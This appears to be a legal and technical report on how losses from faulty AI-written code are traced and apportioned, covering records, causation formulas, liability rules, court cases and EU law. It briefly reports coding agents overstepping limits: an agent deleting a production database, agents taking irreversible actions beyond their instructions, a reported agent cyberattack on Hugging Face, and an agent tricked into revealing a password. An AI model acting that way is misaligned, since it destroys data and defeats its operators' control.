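Labelling AI-assisted code is a low-effort remedy, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tried it in 2026. An early version of the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" label naming the AI tool and model version. In July, Brauner (2026) shortened this to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that product names gave AI companies free advertising and added little useful information. The change also removed the detail that could link a group of faulty commits to one model.

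The next day another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed dropping the label because contributors used it inconsistently and its purpose was unclear. Pinchart (2026) replied that a separate kernel document still asked contributors to disclose their use of code-generation tools. Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior maintainer, wanted to keep the label to help reviewers decide how to review a patch, but later supported dropping it.

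By October, a missing label was almost no evidence that a commit had been made without AI. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 commits in the upcoming kernel version carried the label, although developers believed AI use was much wider. Labels can also disadvantage honest contributors. One developer complained on the kernel mailing list that poor AI-written patches would go unlabeled anyway, while a label on a good patch would create prejudice against it.

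The current Linux kernel documentation on coding assistants no longer asks for the label. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report that maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, but prefer to have this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. Cover letters do not normally become part of the commit history, so LPAR's complaint that it will be harder to tell whether a later defect came from AI-written code is reasonable, though it was already hard because so few contributors used the label.

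The kernel project still requires human sign-off. Its current documentation states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags". A person must add the tag, which certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement about the contributor's right to submit the code. That person must also review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. The tag is good evidence of who accepted responsibility but weak evidence of a review, because a contributor can add it without reading the code.

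An integrator could ask reviewers to record what they checked and attach the test results, which would provide evidence that the tools do not create. This would take time on every change, and some reviewers would soon fill in the record out of habit. Farrag and Saber acknowledge a similar objection, that a compulsory record may show compliance instead of judgement. Test results are more convincing than a ticked box because somebody had to run the tests to get them.

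Attaching the original prompt would also help. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes missing context, including the reasons for a change, as reviewers' main difficulty. A prompt saved for the reviewer would also be available to an investigator after a failure.

### Signed build records

A signed build record connects the code that somebody approved to the software that ran. The build system calculates a hash for both the source code and the finished software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The build system then lists its steps and signs the record with a cryptographic key. SLSA is a standard for such records, in-toto is a framework for recording and checking each step, and Sigstore is a set of tools for signing software. Farrag and Saber note that all three can establish that a step ran and which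 named identity ran it, but not that a person reviewed the change.

Comparing hashes could show whether the managed-services firm edited the migration script after the integrator approved it, because any edit would change the script's hash. If the hashes matched, the integrator could not blame a later edit. However, a script can be faulty even if its signature is valid.

Both firms would have to protect their signing keys, use compatible formats and keep the records. They would also have to prevent changes from reaching the live system by any other route. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a direct request to the infrastructure provider, so the deletion would not have appeared in a signed build record.

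### Rights to logs from every supplier

Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, but a company cannot hand over a log it has deleted. Mayer Brown advises securing rights to agent logs, prompts and model versions. Those rights should come with a requirement to keep the records for at least as long as the client has to bring a claim, since a fault may stay hidden for months.

Some platform records disappear much sooner. According to Farrag and Saber, GitHub keeps Git events, such as someone pushing new code, in its audit log for seven days. It deletes automated workflow runs still waiting for approval after 30 days. An integrator that exported the audit log once a month would lose about three-quarters of the Git events, so the contract needs to specify how often to export the log as well as how long to keep the copies.

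The client's contracts with the integrator and the managed-services firm should also require each firm to record the hash of the commit it approved or deployed, so an investigator can match one firm's records to the other's. Records of the same event can still conflict. According to Cursor's documentation, GitHub may show a pull request as closed instead of merged after Cursor's merge queue has merged it.

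These clauses do not bind the model provider. The integrator can partly make up for this by saving the agent's session log when the engineer finishes the task. But it cannot save records that the provider does not share, such as the provider's internal instructions or a record of experiments on the provider's servers. It would have to negotiate access to those in its own contract with the provider.

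Keeping more logs also creates risks. An agent's log may contain passwords, access tokens or records about the client's customers, and each extra copy gives attackers another chance to steal them. The integrator may also object that its prompts reveal working methods it uses for other clients. The parties could share only the logs for the affected change, remove passwords before storing them, and let an outside investigator read the sensitive parts.

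The contract should also set a rule for missing records. For example, the parties could agree to presume that the managed-services firm skipped the restore test unless the firm can produce the result. Without such a rule, a supplier may be harder to sue if it keeps no records than if it keeps careful ones, because careful records may give the client the evidence it needs for a claim.

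## How a loss with several causes is split

Records can show who wrote, approved and deployed a change, but not how much of the loss each company should bear. If the contracts leave that open, a court decides which acts caused the loss, then which of the companies responsible for those acts are liable, and finally how to divide the damages among them. The rules vary between countries and, in the United States, between states.

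### The but-for test

Lawyers usually test causation by asking whether the loss would have happened but for a particular act or omission. In the worked case, a sound script, a careful review, a staging test or a restore test would each have prevented all or nearly all of the $10m loss. All four companies' acts or omissions therefore meet this test, as they met the one that Porter and colleagues suggest.

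This stops the companies from avoiding liability by blaming each other. The managed-services firm cannot defend itself by saying that the integrator should have caught the fault, because the firm's own restore test would also have prevented the loss. But the legal test gives only a yes or no answer, so a court cannot use it to divide the loss between a company with half the fault and one with a twentieth.

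The but-for test can also miss a cause altogether. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) uses a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later, so under the test Suzy did not break it. Similarly, if two suppliers each ran a faulty script on the same night, and either script would have ruined the same records, both could truthfully say that the loss would have happened anyway. Common-law courts generally make an exception in such cases, since otherwise nobody would pay.

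Companies that write "but for" into a contract may get a different test from the one courts use for negligence. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* reports that in January 2026 a federal court read the phrase broadly in an insurance policy's definition of loss.

### Two formulas for dividing responsibility

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. They count an act as a cause if it would have been decisive after some change to the other facts. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it decisive.

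The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote was decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. In the bottle example, Suzy has a degree of 1/2 because her throw becomes decisive once Billy's is removed. Billy has a degree of 0 because his rock never hit the bottle.

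The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, comes from game theory and divides a total among the members of a group. Applied to a failure, it treats the causes as if they arrived one at a time. Each cause receives the loss that its arrival adds, averaged over every possible order of arrival. With n causes, the share of cause i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

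where S is a set of causes that arrived before i, |S| is the number of causes in it, and v(S) is the loss those causes would produce without any others. The sum covers every set S that does not include i.

An example shows how the two measures differ. An integrator releases a faulty change (A). An alert would normally call in an engineer in time to reverse the change, but the client has switched off the alert (B) and the managed-services firm has nobody on call (C). The failure requires A and either B or C, and all three have happened.

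A is decisive as things stand, so its degree is 1. B is not decisive, because nobody was on call to answer an alert. It would have been if the managed-services firm had staffed the rota. That is one change, so B's degree is 1/2. By the same reasoning, C's degree is also 1/2.

The Shapley value is based on the six orders in which A, B and C can arrive. In ABC, the failure happens when B arrives, and in ACB it happens when C arrives. In the other four (BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA), it happens when A arrives. A's share is therefore 4/6, and B and C have 1/6 each.

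| Cause | Passes the but-for test? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share | Share of a $900,000 loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: faulty change (integrator) | Yes | 1 | 2/3 | $600,000 |
| B: alert switched off (client) | No | 1/2 | 1/6 | $150,000 |
| C: nobody on call (managed-services firm) | No | 1/2 | 1/6 | $150,000 |

Both measures correct the but-for test, which would clear the client and the managed-services firm even though the failure needed at least one of their omissions. Only the Shapley shares can be used to set what each party pays, because they always add up to the whole loss. The degrees here add up to 2. Someone could scale them down to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, but nothing in the definition justifies doing so.

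Neither formula helps much in the worked case. All four causes were necessary, so each has a degree of 1 and a Shapley share of 25%, or $2.5m. The provider would pay five times its assumed share, and the integrator would pay half of its assumed share.

The result also depends on how the investigators count the causes. Suppose they decided that the integrator had given the agent vague instructions and treated this as a fifth necessary cause, separate from the approval. With five causes of equal weight, the integrator's share would rise to 40% and each other party's would fall to 20%. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the choice of variables for such a model may not be obvious. In a lawsuit, each company would hire an expert to list the causes in a way that favored it.

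### Why courts weigh fault and control

Counting causes leaves out how careless each party was. A reviewer who misses a subtle fault after two hours of reading and one who approves the script unread can be equally necessary to the loss, but hardly anyone would assign them equal shares of it. Chockler and Halpern deliberately exclude each party's intentions and alternatives from their measure, which they do not present as a test of moral responsibility.

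Chockler and Halpern offer a separate measure of blame, which accounts for what a party knew. It averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the party considered possible, weighted by how likely each one seemed. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who it is. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. They add that in legal arguments, what a person should have known may matter more than what they did know.

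Suppose a careful integrator would have seen a 10% chance that the client and the managed-services firm would both skip their checks. In the other 90% of cases, approving the faulty script would have done no lasting harm. The integrator's degree of blame is then 0.1. This measure rightly distinguishes an integrator that knew about the waived test from one that did not. But the parties would argue about the 10% instead of the 50%, and an integrator could lower its blame simply by having good reason to trust everybody else.

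Under England's Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a judge divides a loss between liable parties in whatever way is "just and equitable", given each one's responsibility for the damage. Judges consider how much each party's conduct contributed to the damage and how blameworthy it was. Control matters to both questions, because a company that could neither see a danger nor act on it has usually done little wrong.

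The assumed percentages in the worked case follow this approach. The provider's script was as necessary to the loss as the integrator's approval, but the integrator could read the script and reject it.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain why a supplier has a weak excuse if it argues that nobody could have foreseen what a coding agent would do. The legal test is whether a company could foresee the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would come about, and published incidents already show that agents exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions. Blycha and colleagues also cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They are promoting a system for registering AI agents, but this part of their argument relies on long-established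 cases. It suggests that an integrator cannot reduce its share of the loss by assigning some of the fault to the agent.

Nobody can calculate the right split under the courts' method, so one judge might reasonably hold the integrator responsible for 50% of the loss and another for 40%. On a $10m loss, that difference is $1m, which may be enough to make a trial seem worthwhile to both sides.

### Joint and several or proportionate liability

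Even when everyone accepts the percentages, the law must still determine who pays if one of the companies cannot. This comparison assumes that all three suppliers are legally liable to the client and that no contract caps or excludes liability. The client was 20% at fault, so it can recover $8m of its $10m loss.

Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the whole $8m from any one of the suppliers. It would probably choose the integrator, which it knows best and which has the largest share of the fault. The integrator's own share is $5m, so it brings contribution claims for $2.5m against the managed-services firm and $0.5m against the model provider. If either is insolvent, the integrator bears that firm's share.

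Under proportionate liability, the client can collect only $5m from the integrator and has to pursue the managed-services firm for $2.5m and the provider for $0.5m. If one of them can't pay, the client bears the missing share.

The table shows where the $10m ends up, in millions of dollars, if each solvent supplier has to contribute only its own share.

| Who can pay, and under which rule | Integrator bears | Managed-services firm bears | Model provider bears | Client bears |
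|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All can pay, either rule | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Managed-services firm insolvent, joint and several | 7.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Managed-services firm insolvent, proportionate | 5.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Integrator insolvent, joint and several | 0 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Integrator insolvent, proportionate | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |

If every company can pay, the choice of rule affects only which party has to pursue the others for payment. If the integrator is insolvent, the choice shifts $5m between the client and the managed-services firm, and neither result looks fair. Joint and several liability would make the managed-services firm pay $7.5m though it was only 25% at fault, while proportionate liability would leave the client with 70% of the loss though it was only 20% at fault.

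Some American states compromise by dividing the missing share among everyone else at fault, including the claimant. The insolvent integrator's $5m would then be split 25:20:5. In total, the managed-services firm would bear $5m, the client $4m and the provider $1m.

Joint and several liability can also make the richest company in the chain pay for the others' fault. If two suppliers were insolvent, the client could collect all $8m from a model provider with 5% of the fault. To prevent this, some states apply the rule only to defendants whose fault exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.

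Under proportionate liability, by contrast, every defendant gains by blaming a company the client has not sued. The integrator would save $2m if it persuaded the court to shift 20 percentage points of its fault to the provider. The client would then have to recover that money from the provider, with which it has no contract. Under joint and several liability, the same argument would not cost the client anything.

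English law generally uses joint and several liability. The Australian state of New South Wales uses proportionate liability for most claims that a lack of reasonable care caused financial loss. In negligence cases, California generally keeps joint and several liability for financial losses, while Georgia makes each defendant pay only its own share.

Contribution claims often recover less than the percentage split would give. In England, a company owes contribution only if it is itself liable to the client for the same damage. A cap in its contract with the client also limits its contribution, so the managed-services firm's $1.2m cap would leave the integrator to bear another $1.3m.

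The client's 20% may not reduce its damages either. If the integrator promised that every record would survive the migration, however much care it took, an English court would not normally reduce the damages for the client's carelessness. The integrator could then owe the full $10m, unless it could show that the client's decision was a breach of contract or the real cause of the loss.

### Losses that only a contract covers

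The calculations above assume that the client can sue the model provider. In many places it probably cannot, because the economic loss rule bars negligence claims for purely economic loss. Sirna (2025), a California trial judge's tentative ruling in a dispute over a car, quotes the state's supreme court, which describes such loss as "financial harm unaccompanied by physical or property damage". English courts apply a similar limit, with exceptions.

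The rule prevents a buyer disappointed by a product from using negligence law to get a better deal than its contract gave it. It also protects companies from a potentially vast number of claims. When one supplier's system fails, it may cause losses for thousands of businesses, most of which never dealt with that supplier.

Fraud can fall outside the rule. In the same ruling, Sirna rejected Ford's argument that the rule barred a claim that the company had concealed a defect. Damage to other property can also fall outside it. Whitney (2024), another tentative California ruling, quotes a decision under which a claimant may still be able to sue when a defective component, such as a window, damages other parts of a larger product, such as a house.

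The client in the worked case could use the window example against the provider, because the faulty script was the component and it damaged records the client had owned for years. But courts disagree about whether electronic records count as property. The client's refunds and lost profit are economic losses, so it could recover them only if they resulted from what the court accepted as property damage.

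If that argument failed, the provider would not be liable to the client in negligence, so the integrator could not normally claim the provider's $0.5m as contribution. The integrator would have to rely on its own contract with the provider.

The client can sue the integrator for breach of contract, so the rule matters less between them. It mainly stops the client from adding a negligence claim to avoid the contract's limits. Such a case can narrow to the contract claim, as in *River Supply, Incorporated v. Oracle America, Inc. et al*, a software dispute in a federal court in California. River Supply sued Oracle for breach of contract and made several other claims, including fraud. It argued that limits on liability hidden behind a hyperlink should not bind it. The court held that the terms were enforceable and dismissed everything except the contract claim, but allowed River Supply to revise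 the dismissed claims.

Suppliers can still owe duties to people outside their contracts. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a case that followed a large data breach at the hotel company Marriott. A federal judge found that Marriott's IT provider, the consulting firm Accenture, owed Marriott's customers its own duty of care. An important reason was Accenture's long, close involvement in implementing and maintaining the compromised security systems. A managed-services firm's role is much closer to Accenture's than a model provider's is.

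### Gross negligence

Gross negligence is carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. American courts often define it as a failure to take even slight care. English law does not treat it as a separate kind of wrong, so its meaning there depends on the contract that uses the term.

The distinction between ordinary and gross negligence matters because many American courts will not let a company limit its liability for gross negligence by contract. If the integrator's engineer read the migration script and missed the fault, that would be ordinary negligence at most, and the integrator's liability cap would apply. If the engineer approved the script without opening it, even though it rewrites live customer records, the client could argue that the integrator took no care at all and was therefore grossly negligent. The integrator's share of the fault might not change much, but the client might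 be able to collect several times more.

Clients therefore have good reason to allege gross negligence whenever a cap is low, but courts do not always let the claim proceed. Aegis, which runs homes for older people, sued its software supplier UKG for gross negligence and fraud after a service outage in 2021. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed an earlier version of the complaint and then the amended one, according to its *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. Aegis had also signed another contract with UKG for the same services in 2022, which made the failure seem less unforgivable.

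### Three disputes over shared fault

In each of the following three disputes, a client and a technology supplier blame each other, or a third company, for a large loss. This makes them useful here, although none is about AI-written code. One has gone to judgment, and the other two were still at an earlier stage in 2026.

***Tata Consultancy Services Ltd v Disclosure and Barring Service* (2024).** In 2012, the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), the public body that checks criminal records for employers in England and Wales, hired Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) to take over its paper-based processes and build a digital system to replace them. DBS had a separate contract with Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) to host the system. The project ran late. In the Technology and Construction Court, TCS said that DBS had mismanaged HPE, and DBS said that TCS's software was not ready to run on any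 servers.

TCS claimed about £125m, and DBS counterclaimed for about £109m. After a trial that took most of autumn 2023, the judge made awards to both sides, which left DBS owing TCS a net sum of just under £5m. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Disclosure and Barring Service v Tata Consultancy Services Limited* (2025), the trial judge called TCS's claim "largely unmeritorious" and the counterclaim "large and unmeritorious", and awarded TCS only 20% of its legal costs.

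The judge did not reach that figure by assigning each side a percentage of the fault. Quadrant Chambers' *Tata Consultancy Services Limited v Disclosure and Barring Service*, a summary from the chambers of DBS's barristers, explains how most of the claims failed. TCS argued that it deserved compensation for any delay for which DBS was "responsible", but the judge held that it had to show that DBS had broken an obligation. So a supplier delayed by the client's other supplier cannot assume that the client will pay for the delay, and has to identify an obligation that the client broke.

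Much of the rest failed on causation. TCS could not prove when one part of the system would have launched if DBS had caused no delay, and the judge found that he could not rely on the analysis by TCS's IT expert. DBS failed to prove that TCS's delays had caused some of the losses it claimed. Both sides spent heavily trying to show what would have happened without the other's delays, as the but-for test requires. The witnesses were describing events from five to seven years earlier, and the judge found most of their memories vague unless a document from the time prompted them.

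DBS lost another £1.592m in payments for TCS's delays because it never issued a report setting out what was wrong. The contract entitled it to the payments only if it issued that report promptly. The Court of Appeal agreed that the missing report defeated the claim, and Building's *When does a contract clause count as a condition precedent?* reports that the judges were unanimous. TCS had to meet a similar notice requirement before claiming for delays that DBS had caused. Under a contract like this one, a client whose staff were too busy fixing a failed system to send the right notice could lose money even if the supplier was entirely at fault, whether people or a coding agent wrote the software.

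**Delta v CrowdStrike.** On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that disabled computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. It puts its loss at $550m in revenue and extra costs, less $50m it saved on fuel, according to a news report reposted by 2LT.

Delta alleges that CrowdStrike barely tested the update before sending it to all customers at once instead of in stages. CrowdStrike admits that the update was flawed. But Delta suffered far more than any other American airline, and CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft both blame Delta for its slow recovery, saying that its IT systems were outdated and that it refused offers of help.

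The worked case does not include this kind of shared fault. The update caused the outage by itself, and Delta's alleged failings could only have prolonged it. A court could therefore divide some of the loss by time. It might ask how quickly an airline with reasonable systems would have recovered, then assign the losses from those days to CrowdStrike and some or all of the rest to Delta. That would rely on evidence about other airlines, which is more reliable than a judge's sense of relative blame. The split matters more under Georgia's negligence rules, because a claimant found at least half at fault generally recovers nothing.

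Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a Georgia judge allowed Delta in May 2025 to try to prove gross negligence. CrowdStrike had argued that Delta's negligence claim and similar claims were improper under Georgia law, and that its subscription agreement authorised it to update Delta's computers. According to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*, the judge found Delta's allegations of unauthorised access sufficient for that claim to proceed.

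The ruling gives little indication of who will win. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* explains that a Georgia court can dismiss a complaint at this stage only if it is certain that no claim could succeed. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Delta to lose or to recover no more than a few million dollars. If the contract's cap applies, the argument over Delta's old systems will hardly matter, because even a small share of $500m would exceed the cap. The two sides were still exchanging evidence, according to the version of *Commitments and Contingencies*, a section of CrowdStrike's securities filings, available in June 2026.

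The household products company Clorox suffered a damaging cyberattack in 2023. Its IT supplier, Cognizant, had run its employee help desk for about ten years. Clorox alleges that the attacker phoned the help desk, asked for login details and got them. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that the complaint includes partial transcripts of the calls. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services" and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity.

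Cognizant's public reply is more about the limits of its job than about causation. If its staff did hand over the passwords and the attacker had no other way in, that act would pass the but-for test. Cognizant can still argue that Clorox should have had other defences against a stolen password. But resetting passwords safely is part of running a help desk, so pointing to a narrow contract is a weak response to this allegation. It would be a stronger response to a complaint that Cognizant had failed to notice the intruder afterwards.

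The attacker is the most blameworthy party in this dispute but is unlikely to pay anything, so the choice between proportionate liability and joint and several liability could matter a great deal. If a court assigned the attacker 60% of the fault, a strict proportionate rule would leave Clorox to bear 60% of the loss itself, even if it had done nothing wrong. Under California's usual rule for financial losses, Cognizant would have to cover the attacker's share if Clorox won its negligence claim. A coding agent's operator could face the same question if an attacker tricked the agent into revealing a password.

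Clorox sued Cognizant for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation (TechRadar, *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*). In March 2026, a California judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim but let most of the $380m suit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*).

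Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit has sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by its agents in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California filed its own suit on 16 November. Blycha and colleagues describe California's suit as a test of whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

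## Legal duties that a contract cannot pass on

The suppliers in the worked case used contracts to limit what they would owe, and courts usually uphold such limits between businesses. But some duties come from statutes, and a contract cannot remove them. Four EU laws and one Californian law matter most for AI-written code. The Product Liability Directive entitles people harmed by defective products to compensation. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices, and the AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the technology that banks and other financial firms depend on. California's AB 316 limits what a defendant may argue when somebody claims that AI caused harm.

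| Law | Whom it binds | Harm or risk | Who enforces it | What contracts can still settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Makers of products and components, their importers and sometimes sellers | Injury, and damage to private property or data | The injured person, in a national court | How the liable companies share the payment |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU | Security flaws and incidents | National authorities | Some terms for custom-made software |
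| AI Act, Article 25 | Providers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | National authorities | The details of the help a supplier gives |
| DORA | Financial firms, and technology suppliers that regulators call critical | Failures of technology in finance | Financial supervisors | Price, liability caps and compensation |
| AB 316 | Defendants that developed, modified or used AI | Any harm that a claimant blames on the AI | California courts | Probably caps and indemnities |

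A company may still recover the cost of meeting such a duty from a supplier, but it remains answerable to claimants and regulators for the duty itself.

### Software as a product

Since the 1980s, EU law has made manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if they were not careless, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the old rules and counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device, over a network or as an online subscription. A company is the manufacturer of software that it develops or has somebody else develop, so a client can be the manufacturer of software it commissioned.

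The new rules start on 9 December 2026. The Directive originally covered products placed on the market after that date and the old law covered those placed before it, so neither covered a product launched on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026". Older software stays under the old law unless somebody substantially modifies it, which broadly means changing its purpose or performance in an unplanned way that increases or alters the danger.

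The Directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, so an integrator cannot avoid a claim by blaming a free library that its coding agent chose.

The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer.

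Whether this rule covers a model provider depends on how the product uses the model. If the finished software calls the model while it runs, as a customer-service chatbot does, the model is probably a component. A coding agent that only wrote the software is more like a machine tool, because no part of it remains in the finished product. The agent's provider could also argue that it supplied only text, since the Directive's introductory notes treat "the mere source code of software" as information and not as a product.

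Those arguments would not help much if the agent itself caused the damage, for example by deleting a private user's family photographs, because the agent would then be the defective product. Its maker could not easily avoid liability by arguing that the behaviour was unexpected. According to the notes, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

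### Why most business losses fall outside

The Directive compensates only natural persons, not companies. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and lost or corrupted data. Purely financial loss, such as lost profit, cannot support a claim by itself.

Even a self-employed person gets limited protection. A self-employed photographer could claim for damage to a camera used both at work and at home, because the Directive excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes. They could not claim for a corrupted address book containing friends and customers, because any professional use of data excludes it. EU legislators set the stricter rule for data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

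The client in the worked case therefore has no claim under the Directive for any of its $10m. It is a company, the damaged records were business data, and most of the loss was profit. The window argument that might help it in California also fails here, since the Directive excludes damage to a product caused by a component that the product's manufacturer built into it. The client can still sue under its contracts or in negligence, because the Directive does not affect those claims.

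### Several liable companies, and the evidence against them

Companies liable under the Directive for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so a person with a valid claim can recover the full amount from any of them. No contract or national law may limit what each company owes the claimant. An integrator whose contract caps its liability at $3m could rely on that cap against the client but not against an injured member of the public.

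A third party's mistake does not reduce the payment either. If a private individual lost data because of the faulty migration, the integrator would owe the same amount even though the client had waived the staging test. The individual's own negligence can reduce the payment, for example if they failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

The company that pays can then pursue the other liable companies under national law. A manufacturer can agree to waive this right against a small software supplier, broadly one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10m in turnover or assets. The Directive leaves such agreements with larger suppliers to national law, so a contractual cap would probably still limit what one business could recover from another.

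The managed-services firm might not be liable to the individual, because the Directive does not cover services as such. It would be liable if it substantially modified the software and put it back into use, or if it supplied a digital service that the software could not function without. Merely deploying the integrator's script would probably not make it liable. The client would have to recover the firm's share through the contract between them.

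The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant does not disclose this evidence, if the product did not meet a safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

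The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but would face excessive difficulty proving it, for instance because of technical complexity. A person suing over an AI system does not have to explain how the model works. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

These powers are more useful than the log access that businesses have to negotiate, but they have gaps. If a company has already deleted its agent logs, the claimant would depend on the rule about excessive difficulty. The Directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a model provider that nobody has sued might withhold its records even if they contain the best evidence.

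A defendant can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This defence does not fit a faulty migration script that one trial run would have exposed. It could matter more for an unusual failure inside a model, although the provider would have to show that the best available tests could not have revealed it.

### Which countries have passed the law

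A directive takes effect through national legislation, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

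Germany has since joined the first group. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law passed and applies from 9 December. On 4 December, *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) found that Austria still had no government bill before parliament. Northern Ireland has the same deadline as the member states (CMS, 2026, *Transposition Time Updates*).

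If a state is late in putting the Directive into national law, an injured person cannot normally enforce the Directive directly against a company. A court would apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the Directive as far as it could. The person might also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

National laws will differ somewhat even after every state has implemented the Directive. Finland will continue to exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps it for most products. Reed Smith also notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts set a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties". That would help claimants, but it may conflict with the Directive, which generally bars states from giving consumers more or less protection than it provides.

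### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act binds the manufacturer of a "product with digital elements", such as an installed program or a connected device. Heaton (2026), in *The EU clock that starts on Friday*, explains that the Act does not cover online software services or hosting. However, remote processing counts as part of the product if the manufacturer provides it and the product needs it to work.

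Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Under Article 13, a manufacturer will have to take care that third-party components, including free open-source ones, do not make its product insecure. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell whoever makes or maintains that component and deal with the flaw in its own product. It must also keep a software bill of materials, which lists at least the product's main components.

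Coding agents make that list more important because an agent may add a software library without the engineer noticing. Code that the agent writes itself is not a third-party component in the same sense, but the Act still covers it, because the manufacturer is responsible for the security of the whole product, no matter who or what wrote the code.

The reporting duties in Article 14 began earlier, on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms. They cover flaws that attackers are already exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that an early warning is due within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available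 for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident.

The manufacturer must report the incident to the national computer security response team and inform affected users. Heaton corrects several accounts that said manufacturers report directly to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A supplier cannot promise its client that it will keep such an incident secret, or wait to report it until the companies in the chain agree on who caused it.

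National authorities can fine a manufacturer up to €15m or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the duties in Articles 13 and 14. The fine does not go to the client, but a breach could still help an injured individual, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead to a presumption of defect under the Product Liability Directive.

For custom-made software, the Act lets the manufacturer and a business customer agree that the customer will pay for security updates, which otherwise have to be free. They can also agree to depart from the requirement for secure default settings. They cannot agree that the manufacturer will ignore a known flaw.

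### Suppliers under Article 25 of the AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 25, the provider of such a system and the suppliers of its tools, services or components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply, though they can negotiate the details. Suppliers of free open-source parts are exempt, unless the part is a general-purpose AI model.

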